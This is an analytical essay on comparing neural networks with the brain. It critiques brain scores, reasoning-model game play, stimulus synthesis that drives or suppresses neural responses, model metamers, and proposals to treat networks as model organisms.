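*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people learning something new. It used an existing dataset of 32 people who were scanned while they learned simple video games whose rules they had to discover. Eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, played the same games from text descriptions. Normally, each model reasoned before every move and could reread its earlier reasoning. In a second condition, the researchers switched the reasoning off, so the model saw only past observations and moves.

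Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's share of levels solved fell from 65 to 18 per cent, and the largest Qwen model's fell from 55 to 19. The paper calls the collapse uniform, but the weakest model solved 11 per cent of levels with reasoning and no model solved fewer than 13 per cent without it, which means the weakest model improved. Turning off reasoning removed both thinking before a move and the written record of earlier thoughts, so the comparison can't show which of them the models needed.

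The brain scores come from a separate procedure. The researchers gave each model the observations a participant had seen, with no reasoning in the text, and recorded its activations before it wrote anything. For the best models, these activations predicted brain activity in visual areas with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10. The networks trained on the games stayed below 0.015, and untrained copies of the language models did far worse than trained ones.

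Botos and colleagues show that the models predict brain activity from a kind of input with which they play badly. Because the researchers never measured a brain score with reasoning in the text, they can't show that removing the reasoning ruined the models' play but left their brain scores intact.

Cutting the history of observations to a tenth of its length hardly affected the brain score, and neither did adding general hints about the games to the prompt. Shuffling the activations in time, even within a single attempt at a level, lowered it substantially. The score therefore seems to depend on how a model represents the recent state of the game. The researchers conclude the same and say their method misses the signals of active learning and planning. The model with the highest brain scores was not among the three that solved the most levels.

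The paper's abstract nevertheless calls these models compelling accounts of human learning and decision making. The brain scores can't support that claim. The behavioural results offer some support, because the best models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. After that, though, people quickly found shorter routes, while some of the models kept repeating their first winning route.

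### Choosing stimuli that control the brain

A network can also guide an intervention on the brain. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, fitted encoding models to recording sites in macaque V4. They then searched for the image that should excite a chosen site most:

x* = argmax w·f(x)

Here f(x) is a layer's response to image x and w holds the fitted weights for that site. A computer started from noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the predicted response. The final images looked like abstract textures and drove a typical site about 39 per cent above the highest rate that natural images had produced. The researchers also tried to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded. Their encoding models accounted for about 89 per cent of the explainable variance on natural images but only about 54 per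 cent on the artificial ones, so the models were less accurate outside the range of images they were fitted on.

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences, and the researchers fitted an encoding model based on GPT2-XL to predict how strongly the language network responded to each. On held-out sentences, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.56. They then used the model to score about 1.8 million sentences and took the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest.

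When new participants read these sentences, the "drive" sentences raised the response by 85.7 per cent and the "suppress" sentences lowered it by 97.5 per cent, both compared with ordinary sentences. These percentages depend on the reference level from which fMRI measures changes, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt. The drive sentences tended to have odd wording or grammar, while the suppress sentences were plain and predictable.

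This is a harder test than an ordinary brain score, because the model had to predict responses to extreme sentences in people it had never been fitted to, and it could easily have failed. The test also avoids some of the usual confounds. The original sentences all had six words, and AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that random order and averaging over participants largely remove the effects of timing.

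Successful control of a brain region still leaves the mechanism open, partly because a model that tracks the wrong variable can control the region well if it has enough stimuli to choose from. Suppose the language network responds only to surprisal, a model tracks only how rare the words are, and the two variables are normally distributed and correlate at 0.6. The 250 sentences with the rarest words, out of 1.8 million, will average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in rarity. They will therefore average 0.6 × 3.9 = 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in surprisal and strongly drive the network. With a correlation of only 0.3, they would still average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in surprisal.

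Tuckute and colleagues found that surprisal and well-formedness largely determine how strongly the language network responds. A researcher could probably choose effective sentences using those two properties alone. To test whether the rest of GPT2-XL matters, she could select sentences for which the full model and a simpler model based only on those properties make opposite predictions, and see which is right.

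Controlling brain activity is valuable even when the mechanism is unknown. For example, doctors might one day use images or sounds to change activity in a patient's brain.

### Stimuli that a network treats as the same

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical, because they excite the eye's three kinds of colour receptor equally. Such pairs are called metamers, and they reveal which differences a visual system discards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. To make a metamer of a photograph x, they started from noise and adjusted it to minimise

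‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where x′ is the adjusted image and f is the response of one layer. If a layer contained a single unit that averaged two pixels, the pixel values (2, 8) and (5, 5) would be metamers.

The researchers made metamers from successive layers of many image and speech networks, and asked people to name the object or the word. People could usually recognise metamers from early layers, but those from late layers were often completely unrecognisable, even though the network gave the same answer as for the original. The same was true of networks trained without labels. Training networks to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their input made the metamers more recognisable, but a gap between people and networks remained.

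Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too. The metamers they did recognise tended to be the ones that people could also recognise. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network, rather than something the task requires any system to ignore. This counts against the strongest versions of the convergence argument.

Metamers also show that encoding models have a limit that no choice of weights can remove. A prediction depends on the stimulus only through f(x), so if two images have the same f(x), every encoding model built on that layer must predict the same brain activity for both. When a person sees a dog in one and noise in the other, some part of her brain must respond differently, and these models can't predict the difference. The recognition test doesn't identify that part, so testing a claim about a particular region would require recording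 brain activity while people look at both images. Feather and colleagues found that ordinary brain benchmarks did not separate the networks in the same way as their test.

Nobody meets such images outside a laboratory, so it is reasonable to judge a network trained on photographs only on photographs if the claim of analogy covers nothing else. But we can then infer little from the claim about how either system recognises objects, because many different methods can work on the same ordinary images, as with the single-pixel networks.

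The test also has the opposite weakness, because a layer that copied the pixels would pass it. Such a layer discards nothing, so its only metamer of an image is the image itself. Recognisable metamers are therefore informative only for layers that discard a lot of information, which is another reason to concentrate on late layers.

### Controlled experiments and model organisms

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) propose replacing rankings by brain score with tests based on controlled experiments. They argue that predicting responses to a large set of images provides little evidence about mechanism when nobody chose the images to test a hypothesis. Psychologists have spent decades varying one factor at a time, and a model of human vision should reproduce their findings. For example, people identify objects mainly by shape,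 while many image networks rely heavily on texture. If a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin, people tend to call it a cat, but these networks tend to label it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks explain very little of the psychological evidence.

Golan and colleagues replied in a commentary that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of one network doesn't count against the rest. This defends the method, but not a claim that a particular network or layer works like a part of the brain. Reproducing a psychological effect doesn't prove a shared mechanism either, since two systems can make the same error for different reasons.

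In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) agrees that brain scores can mislead, but proposes treating a pretrained network as biologists treat a mouse or a fruit fly, as a complex system that nobody built to test a theory and that researchers have to probe. Her example is a language model, trained only on text, that could predict activity in the auditory cortex. Her team suspected that the predictions relied on word length, because words with more letters usually have more sounds. When they located and disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

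That was also a controlled experiment, but the factor that varied was inside the network instead of in the stimulus. Bowers and Toneva disagree less about experiments than about what to do when a network fails one. Bowers treats the failure as evidence against the model. Toneva suggests "brain-tuning" the network, which means training it further to predict brain recordings made while people listen to stories or watch films.

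Mice and humans share ancestors, so biologists have a reason to expect shared mechanisms before they run any experiments. A language model has no ancestors in common with us, which weakens the comparison with a mouse. Toneva accepts that researchers must first work out how a network's computations relate to the brain, but this means they can't rely on that relation when they choose the network as their model organism.

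Brain-tuning could also strengthen the kind of confound in Toneva's example. In ordinary stories, words with more letters tend to have more sounds, so a network tuned on stories could raise its score by counting letters more accurately. Toneva reports that tuned networks predict brain activity for new people and new stories, and that they use features beyond word length. Success on new stories doesn't rule out letter counting, because those stories contain the same correlation. The use of other features is better evidence, provided that the researchers removed word length before measuring it.

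Her example also shows how the two approaches could work together. Disrupting word length may have disrupted related information, since short words also tend to be common, so the experiment would be stronger with stimuli that separate length from these other properties. For example, "though" has six letters but only two sounds, while "box" has three letters and four sounds. If a network predicts activity in the auditory cortex only from the number of letters, its predictions for such words should be wrong even before anyone alters the network.
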